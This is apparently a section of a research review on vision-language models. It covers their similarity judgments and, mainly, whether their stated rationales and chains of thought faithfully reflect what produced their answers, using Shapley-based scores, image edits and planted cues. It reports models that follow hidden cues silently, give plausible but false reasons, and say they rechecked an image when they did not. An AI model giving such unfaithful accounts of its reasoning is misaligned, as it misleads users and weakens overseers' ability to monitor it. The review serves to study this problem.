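A model's knowledge of objects may also help it compensate for weak visual information. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues studied three models built on CLIP and found that CLIP's output contains information about meaning that a language model can use directly. They argue that the language model can enrich weak visual features. This may have happened in Qwen2-VL, although Du and colleagues did not test it.

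### Image networks and chatbots differ from people in opposite ways

Networks trained only on pictures give more weight to appearance than people do. The Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way* describes a study in which Florian Mahner, Martin Hebart and others derived dimensions from image-recognition networks with the method they had used on the human THINGS data. People relied mostly on dimensions related to meaning, while the networks relied more on shape and colour, a difference the researchers call visual bias. Even dimensions that seemed to match did so only approximately. For example, the networks' "animal-related" dimension left out many animals and included many non-animals.

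A larger study suggests that the dimensions networks share mostly involve meaning. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) derived 50 dimensions from each of 162 networks and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks. Participants then looked at the pictures that scored highest on 1,059 of these dimensions. They judged 80% of the most widely shared dimensions to be about meaning, or about meaning and appearance together. They could find no common theme in 78% of the dimensions most specific to one network. The shared dimensions better predicted human similarity judgments, but the specific ones contributed just as much to a network's own similarities. Much of the difference between image networks and people may therefore come from groupings that make no sense to a human observer, rather than from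 colour or shape.

Chatbots tend to err in the opposite direction from image networks, giving colour less weight than people do. Gemini Pro Vision did this with everyday objects, and GPT-4o did it with the hue of rocks. The difference may come partly from the method, because researchers usually test image networks by their features and chatbots by their answers. In Qwen2-VL, these two methods gave very different results. A fair comparison would use the same method on both kinds of model.

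### Seeing or guessing

If a chatbot turns pictures into words, it should do about as well when someone else supplies the words. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) tested this for colours in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They gave GPT-4 pairs of colours in different forms, asked it to rate how similar the colours were, and correlated its ratings with people's.

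| What GPT-4 received | Correlation with people |
| --- | --- |
| Pictures of the two colours | 0.77 |
| The nearest standard colour names | 0.79 |
| Numerical colour codes | 0.84 |
| Words that people associate with each colour | 0.53 |

GPT-4's colour judgments matched people's about as well when it was given names as when it was given pictures. The small difference means little, because the researchers averaged ten ratings per pair for the names but could collect only one for the pictures, and averaging usually raises a correlation. The study also covered pitch, loudness, taste, timbre and speech sounds, but compared words with pictures only for colour. The comparison shows that text contains enough information to judge colours roughly as people do, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 ignored the pictures, because the names described the same colours.

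*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, June 2026) tested eleven models on 540 pictures with questions from existing tests, plus four new questions about each picture written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini wrote the hardest version from the picture alone, so the question could not borrow wording from the original. All eleven models did much worse on this version than on the original questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.3% to 35.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 64.6% to 31.6%, and Phi-4 Multimodal from 49.8% to 10.0%.

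Singla and colleagues attribute the drops in score largely to a reliance on the wording of questions and on memorised knowledge, but their own test without pictures makes this doubtful. Six open models answered 40% to 69% of the original questions correctly with the pictures, but only 5% to 9% without them. Guessing from the text alone can therefore explain only a few points of their scores, whereas Phi-4 lost 40 points. The new questions were probably just harder. Human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers that Gemini wrote for the hardest version, compared with 12% to 22% for the other versions.

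If a model recognises something in a picture and then answers from memory, withholding the picture won't reveal it. Researchers have to change the picture so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) did this with classic visual illusions and found that many models kept giving the same answer after the change. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked models to count overlapping circles arranged like the Olympic logo. Of Gemini 1.5 Pro's wrong answers for images with more than five circles, 99.7% were "five".

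In a similarity test, a model might likewise recognise the three objects and then compare what is generally true of them, for example by treating an unripe tomato as red. This would also help to explain why GPT-5-mini matched people better when it was given the names of objects than when it was given photographs.

### Wording and order

The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 86% of the time when asked whether two circles were overlapping and 95% when asked whether they were touching, while GPT-4o's score changed by only two points. But poor wording can't account for most of the errors on these tasks. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning didn't help when Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tried them, and Fu and colleagues gained little from their automatic search for better prompts.

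A preference for certain positions or letters is a more serious problem. Fu and colleagues measured it by comparing how often a model chose each option with how often that option was correct:

distance = ½ × Σ |share of the model's answers − share of correct answers|

The distance is the share of a model's answers that would have to move to other options for the model to choose each option as often as it was correct. If each of four options is correct a quarter of the time and a model always chooses A, the distance is ½ × (0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.75. On the test with a different object among three or four, the distance was 0.39. Training the language model reduced it to 0.07, while training the encoder reduced it only to 0.16.

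Some recent models still have a related problem. On the THINGS triplets that Athreya and Malladi used, GPT-5.4 did hardly any better than it would have by always choosing whichever position was most often correct. Asking about the pictures in every order, as McKnight and Fyshe did, cancels out a mild preference for one position, but it doesn't help when a model always picks the first picture, because each of the three comes first equally often and the result is a tie.

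## Does an explanation given with a choice describe what produced it?

Du and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision for reasons as well as choices in the odd-one-out task. They told GPT-3.5 to "give the answer first and then explain in detail". Gemini Pro Vision had to give its answer, then the object's location, then an explanation. The researchers extracted the choices with a simple text search and used only those to build embeddings and compare the models with people. The paper reports no analysis of the reasons. Its findings about what the models attend to, such as "protective" rather than "red", therefore come from patterns in the choices and don't show whether the models explained those choices correctly.

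### When the answer comes first

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on the input and the tokens already written. If x is the input (the pictures and the question), a is the answer and r₁ to rₙ are the tokens of the rationale, the probability of the whole reply is:

P(a, r₁, …, rₙ | x) = P(a | x) × P(r₁ | x, a) × … × P(rₙ | x, a, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

A post-hoc rationale, one given after the choice, cannot have caused that choice. The probability of the answer, P(a | x), depends only on the input x, so deleting the rationale or replacing it with nonsense would not change the answer. The request for a rationale could have caused the choice, because it is part of x.

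A rationale written after the choice can still be accurate, because the model can use the numbers it computed for the pictures while writing it. If the numbers that represent an object's shiny surface led to the choice, they can also lead the model to write "metallic".

However, the answer a appears in every later term, so the rationale also depends on which picture the model has just named. If the model had named a different one by chance, it could well have given a reason for that one too. A small experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows how strongly earlier text can influence a model's output. The model reasoned and answered several times in a row, with its previous attempts still in its context. After one round, the probability of repeating its answer rose to nearly 100%, although the answers were no more accurate.

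Many newer models reason before they reply, sometimes in text that the user doesn't see. The explanation they give below the answer is still post-hoc, but the earlier reasoning may have affected the choice.

### When the reasoning comes first

Reasoning text that a model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought. If c is that text, the answer's probability becomes P(a | x, c), so the text can change the answer, sometimes for the worse. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) describes tests of Vision-R1, a vision-language model trained to reason. When the researchers stopped its reasoning early and made it answer, it correctly answered most of the questions it had got wrong after reasoning at length.

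But the model still has the pictures and the question, which may be enough to determine its answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested when a model settles on its answer. They interrupted the text-only model Qwen3-4B after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer. The answer changed on only 32% of the questions. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

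Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, ran a similar test on 18 models from the Qwen and InternVL families, using illustrated questions in mathematics, physics and science. The models often favoured their final answer before they had written anything, or within the first few steps. Later steps mostly made them more confident in it, whether or not it was right. The researchers measured how much the reasoning helped as follows:

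net gain = share of wrong first answers corrected − share of right first answers overturned

If reasoning corrects 30% of the wrong answers and overturns 10% of the right ones, the net gain is 0.2. Models trained to reason had larger gains than the others, and their accuracy in mathematics kept rising as they wrote more. On the science questions, most models were already accurate after little reasoning. Choosing the odd one out of three everyday objects requires no long calculation, so models seem likely to decide early there too, but neither study tested this.

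The wording of a chain of thought does not show whether the model has already settled on an answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) identified the point at which gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, had written enough reasoning to produce its final answer. Corrupting the text before that point did far more damage than corrupting the text after it, yet in the later text the model often appeared to doubt or recheck its answer.

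A corruption test could change a model's answer even if the model made little use of the reasoning steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) argues that a model given a finished chain of thought mainly follows any explicit statement of the answer in it, such as "the answer is X", so changing that statement could be enough to change the answer.

### Removing one property from the embedding

Checking a rationale requires evidence about the choice other than the model's own explanation. In a hypothetical triplet of a grey steel bucket, a brown wooden crate and a brown wooden barrel, a model picks the bucket as the odd one out "because it is metallic". That explanation is plausible, but the bucket is also the only grey object, so a model that compared only colours would have made the same choice.

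Du and colleagues' relevance score estimates which property mattered. They start with the embedding fitted to a model's choices and calculate the probability of each choice in a triplet. Then they delete one dimension from all three objects and calculate the probabilities again:

relevance of a dimension = P(choice) − P(choice without that dimension)

Suppose, again for illustration, that the model's choices depend mainly on material. The crate and the barrel each score 1.2 on "wooden" and 0.3 on "brown", and the bucket scores only on "metallic" and "grey". The similarity of the crate and the barrel is 1.2² + 0.3² = 1.53, and the bucket's similarity to each is zero. The probability of picking the bucket is exp(1.53) / [exp(1.53) + 1 + 1] = 0.70. Without "wooden", this probability falls to 0.35, so the relevance of "wooden" is about 0.34. If the choices depended mainly on colour, the values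 for "wooden" and "brown" would be swapped.

| Dimension removed | Relevance if material is the main cause | Relevance if colour is the main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wooden | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Brown | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Metallic | 0 | 0 |
| Grey | 0 | 0 |

In this type of embedding, an object is the odd one out because of what the other two share. Only the bucket has a value for "metallic", so that dimension scores zero even when material is the cause of the choice. To check the model's stated reason, a researcher would have to look at "wooden", which the other two objects share.

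The score also requires an embedding that represents material and colour separately. Gemini's embedding had dimensions for materials but hardly any for particular colours, and the human embedding has a dimension that combines them, "wood/brownish", so neither could separate material from colour as causes of the choice in this triplet. The score also describes the basis for the embedding's prediction, which can differ from the model's choice. Gemini's embedding mispredicted more than a third of the model's held-out choices, and it can't represent a preference for one position.

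The method is better at showing general tendencies than at checking a single rationale. For example, Du and colleagues found that keeping only the 2 to 10 strongest dimensions of each object preserved 95% to 99% of the predictive performance of Gemini's embedding. Preserving that much for people required 7 to 13 dimensions. A model's rationale that names only one or two properties could therefore be nearly complete.

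### Comparing what the answer and the rationale depend on

Another approach is to measure which parts of the input affected the answer and which affected the rationale. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) introduced one such measure, CC-SHAP, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result fairly among the players who produced it. Here the players are pieces of the input, such as words or patches of a picture. The researchers hide different combinations of pieces and record how the probability of the model's output changes. A piece's Shapley value is the average change in that probability when they add the piece to different combinations of the others.

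Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.3 with neither the picture nor the question, 0.5 with only the picture, 0.4 with only the question and 0.8 with both. Adding the picture raises the probability by 0.2 if the question is hidden and by 0.4 if it is visible, so the picture's value is the average, 0.3. The question's value is the average of 0.1 and 0.3, or 0.2. The two values add up to 0.5, the whole rise from 0.3 to 0.8.

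The researchers compute these values for the answer and for every token of the rationale. They turn the values into proportions and average them over the rationale's tokens. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the answer's list of proportions and the rationale's. A score of 1 means both depend on the same pieces of the input in the same proportions, and −1 means the contributions are exactly opposite. The values are estimates, because an input with 36 patches and 36 text tokens has 2⁷² possible combinations and the method samples 145 of them.

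Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, applied the measure to four open vision-language models from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 billion parameters. In some tasks the models answered questions about photographs, and in others they chose between a correct caption and a slightly altered one. The study used 100 examples from each dataset. The table shows results for post-hoc rationales. The image shares are for VQA, one of the sets of photograph questions, and the last column is an average over the caption tests.

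| Model | Image's share in the answer | Image's share in the rationale | CC-SHAP, photograph questions | CC-SHAP, captions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BakLLaVA | 13% | 37% | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 3% | 31% | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 11% | 16% | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 15% | 17% | 0.43 | 0.12 |

In all four models and on every set of questions, the picture contributed more to the rationale than to the answer, though text contributed more than the picture to both. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model would use the image so little when it answers and then use it more to explain a decision already made.

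The rationales may have been justifications for answers that were produced some other way. But a rationale usually has to describe the picture, while an answer may be a single letter, so some difference in image share is likely even when the rationale is faithful. A large text share doesn't mean that the model ignored the picture either, because the answer has to depend on the question, which is text. mPLUG-Owl3, the newest of the four models, had the highest scores and the smallest differences in image share. All four are now old, and current models may behave differently.

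CC-SHAP would not settle the case of the bucket. The grey colour and the metal surface are in the same patches of the picture, so an answer that depended on colour and an explanation about metal could get a high score. The score would be low if the answer depended mostly on the wording of the question while the explanation depended mostly on the bucket.

### Editing the picture

Editing the picture can help show whether a model compares colour or material. If the bucket stays steel but turns brown, a model that compares materials should still pick it, but one that compares colours should not. The table shows the expected results for different causes and edits.

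| What produced the choice | Bucket made brown | Bucket made wooden | Both changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Material | still picked | no longer favoured | no longer favoured |
| Colour | no longer favoured | still picked | no longer favoured |
| Either one is enough | still picked | still picked | no longer favoured |
| Position in the row | still picked | still picked | still picked |

These predictions assume that each edit changes only one property. But turning steel into wood also changes the gloss and texture, so an experimenter would need several versions of the picture. Repeating each question would also help distinguish a real change from random variation.

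Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, automated a test of this kind for ordinary questions about pictures. A vision-language model answers a question and then explains its answer. A language model extracts the visual features the explanation mentions, and an image editor changes one of them. The vision-language model then answers and explains again, and a language model checks whether the new answer and the new explanation both fit the edited picture. For example, one model explained that it had recognised a racket by its strings. When the researchers replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and its explanation still mentioned the strings.

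A model that gives the same answer after a feature is removed from the image has not necessarily failed. If it recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it can still recognise the car by its tyres and windscreen when the headlights are gone. It fails only if its explanation still cites the headlights.

On 300 picture-and-question pairs, the share of edits that led to both an acceptable answer and an acceptable explanation ranged from 0.44 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Answers were generally more consistent with the edited pictures than explanations were. The automatic judge seems reasonably accurate, since it matched two human reviewers in 83 of the 88 cases where the reviewers agreed with each other. But Gemini's score fell from 0.60 to 0.54 when GPT-5.2 replaced the model that extracted the features and judged the results. The check on the edits was also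 loose, because an edit could pass even if almost 30% of the pixels outside the target area had changed.

A failure can mean either that the model never relied on the strings, or that it relied on what it took to be strings and then didn't notice that they were gone. In the second case, the first explanation could have been faithful, and the error was in perception.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that an explanation is true. Suppose the model picked the bucket because of its colour but said "because it is metallic". The test would change only the feature the model mentioned, so the new picture would show a grey wooden bucket. The model might pick it again and explain that it is the only grey object. Both the answer and the explanation would fit the new picture, so the model would pass even though its original explanation was false. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a pass shows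 only that the test found no inconsistency. To catch this error, researchers also have to change something the model did not mention, as they do in experiments with planted cues.

### Does asking for an explanation change the choice?

A request for an explanation is part of the model's input, so it could affect the choice the model is supposed to explain. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested four models on pictures of everyday objects, textures, flowers and pets. The models saw one or five labelled examples of each category and then had to classify a new picture. The researchers asked for the label alone or with one of four kinds of explanation. The most demanding kind was in formal logic and required the model to define each category, list what it observed in the picture and derive the label from those definitions and observations.

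| Model | Label only | Plain explanation | Formal logic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 97.2% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 94.4% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.5% | 90.3% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | 95.1% | 92.7% | 83.0% |
| Average | 93.8% | 93.6% | 90.1% |

Asking for a plain explanation hardly changed the models' average score. The score fell with formal logic, but most of that drop came from Qwen3 VL 8B, the smallest model. Without that model, the average fell by less than one point. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that having to explain makes classification harder, but their results give little reason to think that asking for a plain explanation changes many choices, at least when the pictures are easy to classify.

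Making a model reason before it answers can have a much larger effect. In Parcalabescu and Frank's tests, BakLLaVA's accuracy on the VQA photograph questions fell from 72% to 31% when it had to reason first, while mPLUG-Owl3's fell only from 86% to 84%. A model that produces a chain of thought may therefore make a different choice from the one it would have made without it.

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues also found correct labels with false explanations. In one case, a model named the right species of flower but gave the wrong number of petals. They had a GPT-5 model grade the explanations, and found that explanations of correct labels more often mentioned features that distinguish the right category from the others. Mentioning such features is therefore a useful sign that the label is right, but it doesn't show that the features produced the label, because the grader had only the picture,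 the possible labels and the model's reply.

### Is consistency enough?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argued that all such tests, including their own, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The tests check whether a model's answers and explanations fit together, but not whether an explanation describes the process that produced the answer. A model could in principle compute its answers and explanations separately and still produce pairs that match. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore regard consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

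The objection is strongest against tests that only compare one piece of output with another, and weaker when an edit identifies a cause. If turning the bucket brown changes the choice and turning it wooden does not, then "because it is metallic" is wrong, whatever happened inside the model. The opposite result would support the explanation for this triplet. But the model might have given the reason anyone would guess from the picture, and such a guess could be wrong for the next triplet.

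Tests of consistency can also contradict each other. A faithful model is supposed to change its answer when its chain of thought is cut short, but not when it is paraphrased. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran both tests on the photograph questions, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral scored 100% on the first and 0% on the second. The questions were open-ended, so almost any intervention changed the wording of the answer, which counted as a pass on the first test and a failure on the second.

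Nobody has a collection of rationales from ordinary models that are known to be faithful, so it is hard to tell which tests of faithfulness work. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to address this by controlling what text-only models treated as true. For example, they could make one copy of a model treat Rihanna as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should then answer that she is not a singer, but for different reasons. For the first copy, a good test should score the explanation "she is a researcher" higher than "she is a lawyer". Choosing between the two at random would be right half the time.

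They tried this with two models on four tasks. For post-hoc rationales, CC-SHAP gave the right one the better score between 47% and 56% of the time in six of the eight model-task pairs. The other two results, 35% and 90%, came from one task, where the attempt to change the model's beliefs often seems to have failed. No test beat chance on every task with both models. Pass/fail tests scored close to zero, partly because they often gave both rationales the same mark, which counted as an error.

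## Do models mention what moved their answer?

Researchers can't discover a cause that a model left out by editing only the features it mentions. They can instead plant a cue that could influence the choice and check whether the model mentions it. Suppose a model is shown a steel bucket, a crate and a barrel, and picks the bucket as the odd one out. The experimenter draws a thick frame around the crate and asks again. Now the model picks the crate "because it is the only one with corners". That is true, and many readers would accept it. But unless the model's answers vary at random, the frame helped cause the new choice, and the explanation omitted it.

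The design goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Turpin, Michael and colleagues planted cues in questions for text-only models. An experimenter asks the same question with and without the cue, finds the cases where the answer changed to the option the cue pointed to, and checks whether the rationale mentions the cue. Unlike CC-SHAP, the method doesn't have to estimate how much each part of the input contributed. But it can test only the cues the experimenter thought to plant, and a rationale that mentions the cue could still leave out other causes.

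### Cues in the text and in the picture

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) tested 12 vision-language models on 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. Each object had a coloured box around it. Each text cue had a rough counterpart in the picture.

| Cue in the text | Cue in the picture |
| --- | --- |
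| A hint such as "According to me, the answer is (A)" | The hint written on the picture |
| Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| The order of the options | Which object is on the left |

Each question came in two versions, one with the cue pointing to the right answer and one with it pointing to the wrong answer. The difference in accuracy between the versions shows how much the cue matters. To rule out chance, the researchers counted the questions a model got right only with the helpful cue (a) and only with the misleading one (b), and computed:

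χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

If a is 20 and b is 5, the result is 225 / 25 = 9, well above the usual threshold of 3.84. They examined rationales only for cues that passed this test, and only on questions where the answer followed the cue. GPT-4.1 then judged whether each rationale gave the cue as a reason, mentioned it but dismissed it, or left it out.

QVQ, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. These four gave the cue as a reason far more often than the other eight models, whose rate was close to zero, but even they acknowledged cues in the picture less often than cues in the text. Balasubramanian and colleagues show the rates only in charts, but they report that models almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or whether an object was on the left or right. The true rates for o4-mini may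 be higher, because OpenAI provides only a summary of its reasoning.

The researchers suggest that models mention a cue when it would seem reasonable to rely on it. A model can easily justify following a hint, but not choosing an object because it was on the left. If they are right, models' explanations will tend to leave out the position preferences that affect many odd-one-out experiments. They acknowledge that they have no theory of why models report some cues and not others.

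Some rationales showed the cue's influence without mentioning it. In one, the model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then answered that the refrigerator was closer. Such reversals were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer. They were rarer with picture cues, which models acknowledge least, so they are least useful for detecting the influence of those cues.

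Balasubramanian and colleagues also used two existing photo collections that already contained a misleading feature. In one, the models had to tell water birds from land birds, some shown against the wrong background, such as a water bird on land. In the other, they had to say whether a celebrity's hair was blond, and the women in that collection are blond more often than the men.

| Model | Accuracy, usual background | Accuracy, wrong background | Gave background as a reason | Gave gender as a reason for hair colour |
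| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 90% | 70% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 85% | 87% | 0% |
| QVQ-72B | 96% | 62% | 88% | 1% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 97% | 49% | 41% | 0% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 95% | 36% | 94% | 0% |

The contrast fits the idea that models give only reasons that sound reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than the results from the planted cues. Gender changed accuracy by at most ten points in any of the 12 models, so even a model that always reported gender's influence would rarely have mentioned it. The photographs also show different people, and some of the blond men may have had darker hair than the blond women, so gender may not have influenced the answers at all.

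### More disclosure, more errors

In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a model that mentioned misleading cues was worse at resisting them. They took questions that a model answered correctly and added marks to the picture, a text hint, or both, all pointing to the same wrong option. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL 7B correctly called an eight-sided shape purple. With either cue added, it said the shape was red and did not mention the cue.

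Their main comparison used 50 such scenes. With only the marks in the picture, Qwen2.5-VL chose the suggested wrong answer 44 times, and 40 of those rationales acknowledged no cue. When the researchers added a misleading text hint, the wrong answers rose to 49, but only six were silent. Silence can fall for two different reasons:

silent error rate = error rate × (1 − share of errors that acknowledge a cue)

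The silent error rate is 0.88 × (1 − 4/44) = 0.80 with the marks alone and 0.98 × (1 − 43/49) = 0.12 with both cues. It fell only because many more of the wrong answers came with an acknowledgment. An evaluator who tracked only silent errors would have seen a large improvement, even though the model's overall error rate rose from 0.88 to 0.98.

The drop in silence is far too large to be due to chance. The rise in errors is less certain, because it amounts to five scenes and the researchers did not plan this comparison in advance. Once they corrected for all the comparisons they had made, the rise could be due to chance. But errors certainly did not fall along with silence, and results from other models and questions are consistent with this. The table shows how many times each model chose the suggested wrong answer, for coloured polygons and for recoloured photographs from the COCO collection.

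| Questions and model | Scenes | Errors, marks only | Of these, silent | Errors, marks and text | Of these, silent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polygons, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 50 | 44 | 40 | 49 | 6 |
| Polygons, Qwen3.5 9B | 48 | 8 | 2 | 24 | 0 |
| Polygons, InternVL3.5 8B | 33 | 31 | 4 | 33 | 0 |
| Polygons, Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 15 | 7 | 16 | 11 |
| Photographs, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68 | 19 | 19 | 57 | 49 or 50 |
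| Photographs, Qwen3.5 9B | 45 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Photographs, InternVL3.5 8B | 41 | 12 | 12 | 27 | 14 |
| Photographs, Gemma 3 4B | 26 | 8 | 7 | 24 | 23 |

Errors rose in all eight rows. Silent errors fell for three of the four models on the polygons but rose for all four on the photographs. Qwen3.5's polygon results show that acknowledging a cue reveals little about whether the model resisted it. With both cues present, it acknowledged at least one in all 48 scenes, but followed them in 24 and resisted them in the other 24. A rationale counts as acknowledging a cue even if it rejects it, so a useful score would have to distinguish acknowledging a cue from rejecting it.

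The greater disclosure in the main comparison was almost entirely about the text hint. Qwen2.5-VL gave 49 wrong answers with both cues present, and its rationales mentioned only the text hint in 35 cases, only the marks in three, both in five and neither in six. So 41 of the 49 rationales left out the marks, about the same proportion as the 40 out of 44 when the marks were the only cue. Some of these omissions may be harmless, because the text hint could have produced the answer by itself. But the marks alone had been enough to produce the wrong answer in most of these scenes, so they probably still had some effect.

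A language model judged whether each rationale acknowledged a cue. Its labels matched human reviewers' labels in 112 of 113 judgments, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the main result.

Asking models to disclose what moved their answer does not solve the problem. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tried a prompt that asked models to give their visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. On 40 polygon scenes, Qwen2.5-VL's silent errors fell from six to zero, but it still got 39 wrong. On 65 of the photographs, its errors rose from 54 to 62. Across 12 combinations of model and task, the prompt increased errors in seven, reduced them in three and made no difference in two.

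### Hints in similarity questions

Anyone can see the correct answer to a question about a polygon's colour. Rahimiakbar and colleagues also used BLINK's two-choice Visual Similarity questions and questions about which of two paintings matches a third in style. They report the results for these two kinds of question together. The table shows how often three commercial models followed two misleading cues on questions they had answered correctly without a cue.

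| Model | Similarity and art style | Polygons | Recoloured photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19 of 22 (19 silent) | 12 of 34 (6 silent) | 0 of 48 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 19 of 21 (4 silent) | 15 of 36 (2 silent) | 2 of 49 (0 silent) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | | 20 of 42 (0 silent) | |

GPT-6 Luna switched to the suggested answer on 19 of the 22 questions about similarity and style and never mentioned a cue when it did. It never followed the cues on the photographs. Claude Haiku 5.5 switched on 19 of 21 but usually acknowledged a cue.

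These samples are very small. With 22 questions, the true rate at which GPT-6 Luna follows the cues could be from about 67% to 95%, and the similarity questions might differ from those about style. A model that guesses gets half of two-option questions right, so some of the answers may have been lucky guesses that any hint could change. Even so, GPT-6 Luna failed to mention the cue in all 19 cases where it switched its answer, so it is unlikely that it usually mentions such cues under these conditions. A model's tendency to mention hints on one task evidently doesn't carry over to another.

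### Does the written reasoning carry the answer?

A cue can affect a model's answer through the rationale even when the rationale doesn't mention it. For example, a mark might lead a model to describe a purple shape as red, and that description might then lead it to answer "red". The rationale would correctly report why the model chose "red" but omit the mark's effect on the description. Researchers can test how much the rationale contributes by replacing it and checking whether the answer changes.

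Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL on 50 recoloured photographs, always with both misleading cues present. They inserted different text before the model's answer, including rationales the model had written for the same questions without the cues.

| Text before the answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0 |
| The rationale written with the cues | 3 |
| The rationale written without the cues | 30 |
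| Only the answer given without the cues | 38 |
| The rationale written without the cues, minus its answer | 1 |

Stating only the earlier answer helped the model more than the rationale written without the cues, and that rationale did not help once the researchers removed the answer from it. This agrees with the argument in *The Last Word Often Wins* that models given a finished chain of thought mainly follow any answer stated in it. But the edited rationales contained mostly general remarks about how to solve the problem, so a detailed description of the picture might still have helped.

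Some models include pictures in their reasoning. DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner zoom in on part of an image, add the enlarged crop to the chain of thought and continue from there. A reader would naturally take the crop as the evidence for the answer. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, replaced the crops with others from the wrong part of the picture. The area shared by the old and new crops was less than a tenth of the total area they covered. For comparison, the researchers left the crops alone and had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the written reasoning. They measured each effect as:

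effect = accuracy after the change − accuracy before it

Wrong crops barely changed accuracy and sometimes improved it slightly, while mistakes in the text hurt it much more. Liu and colleagues blame the training, which rewarded the models for including crops but not for choosing useful ones.

The comparison is somewhat biased against crops, because the full picture remains in the model's input and the model can ignore a bad crop and still answer correctly. Incorrect text can also contain a wrong conclusion, which a crop can't. But if a model answers equally well with the wrong crop, its answer didn't depend on the crop it displayed, however convincing that crop looks.

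### Looking again at a picture that has changed

Models that reason at length often write that they are going to check the image again. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) switched the picture partway through a model's reasoning to test whether it does look again. They made 800 pairs of similar pictures, each with one question, usually mathematical, that had a different correct answer for each picture. After a model had reasoned about the first picture, the researchers added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to its reasoning, replaced the picture with the second one and let the model continue.

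The researchers tested 15 open models. In the table, "Thinking" versions are trained to reason at length and "Instruct" versions are not. The last column shows what happened when the request to look again came from a separate user message rather than the model's own text.

| Model | One picture throughout | After the switch | After the switch, when the user asks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
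| Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The two pictures in each pair were about equally hard, so the switch itself caused most of the drop. The Thinking versions lost the most, and they did worse the more of their earlier reasoning the researchers kept. The Thinking version of ERNIE-4.5-VL had the largest drop, from 79.9% to 19.6%.

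The last column shows that the models could read the new picture. A user's request may also suggest that the first answer was wrong, but changing an answer blindly would not raise accuracy to 85.4%. The added sentence was not the problem either, since models wrote such phrases themselves in at least 87% of their responses, and accuracy was no better when the researchers switched the picture at one of those points.

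Shi and colleagues also measured the models' attention to the picture. It rose only about half as much after a model wrote that it would check the picture as after the user asked it to. Doubling the attention weights for the picture raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking from 36.6% to 54.8%, so too little attention to the picture was one cause of the failure, though probably not the only one.

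In ordinary use the picture doesn't change, so relying on earlier notes about it is usually sensible. But the models were wrong to write that they were checking the picture when their answers still depended mostly on those notes. A reader who trusts an answer more because the model "checked" the picture is relying on a step that may have had little effect.

### Naming differences that aren't there

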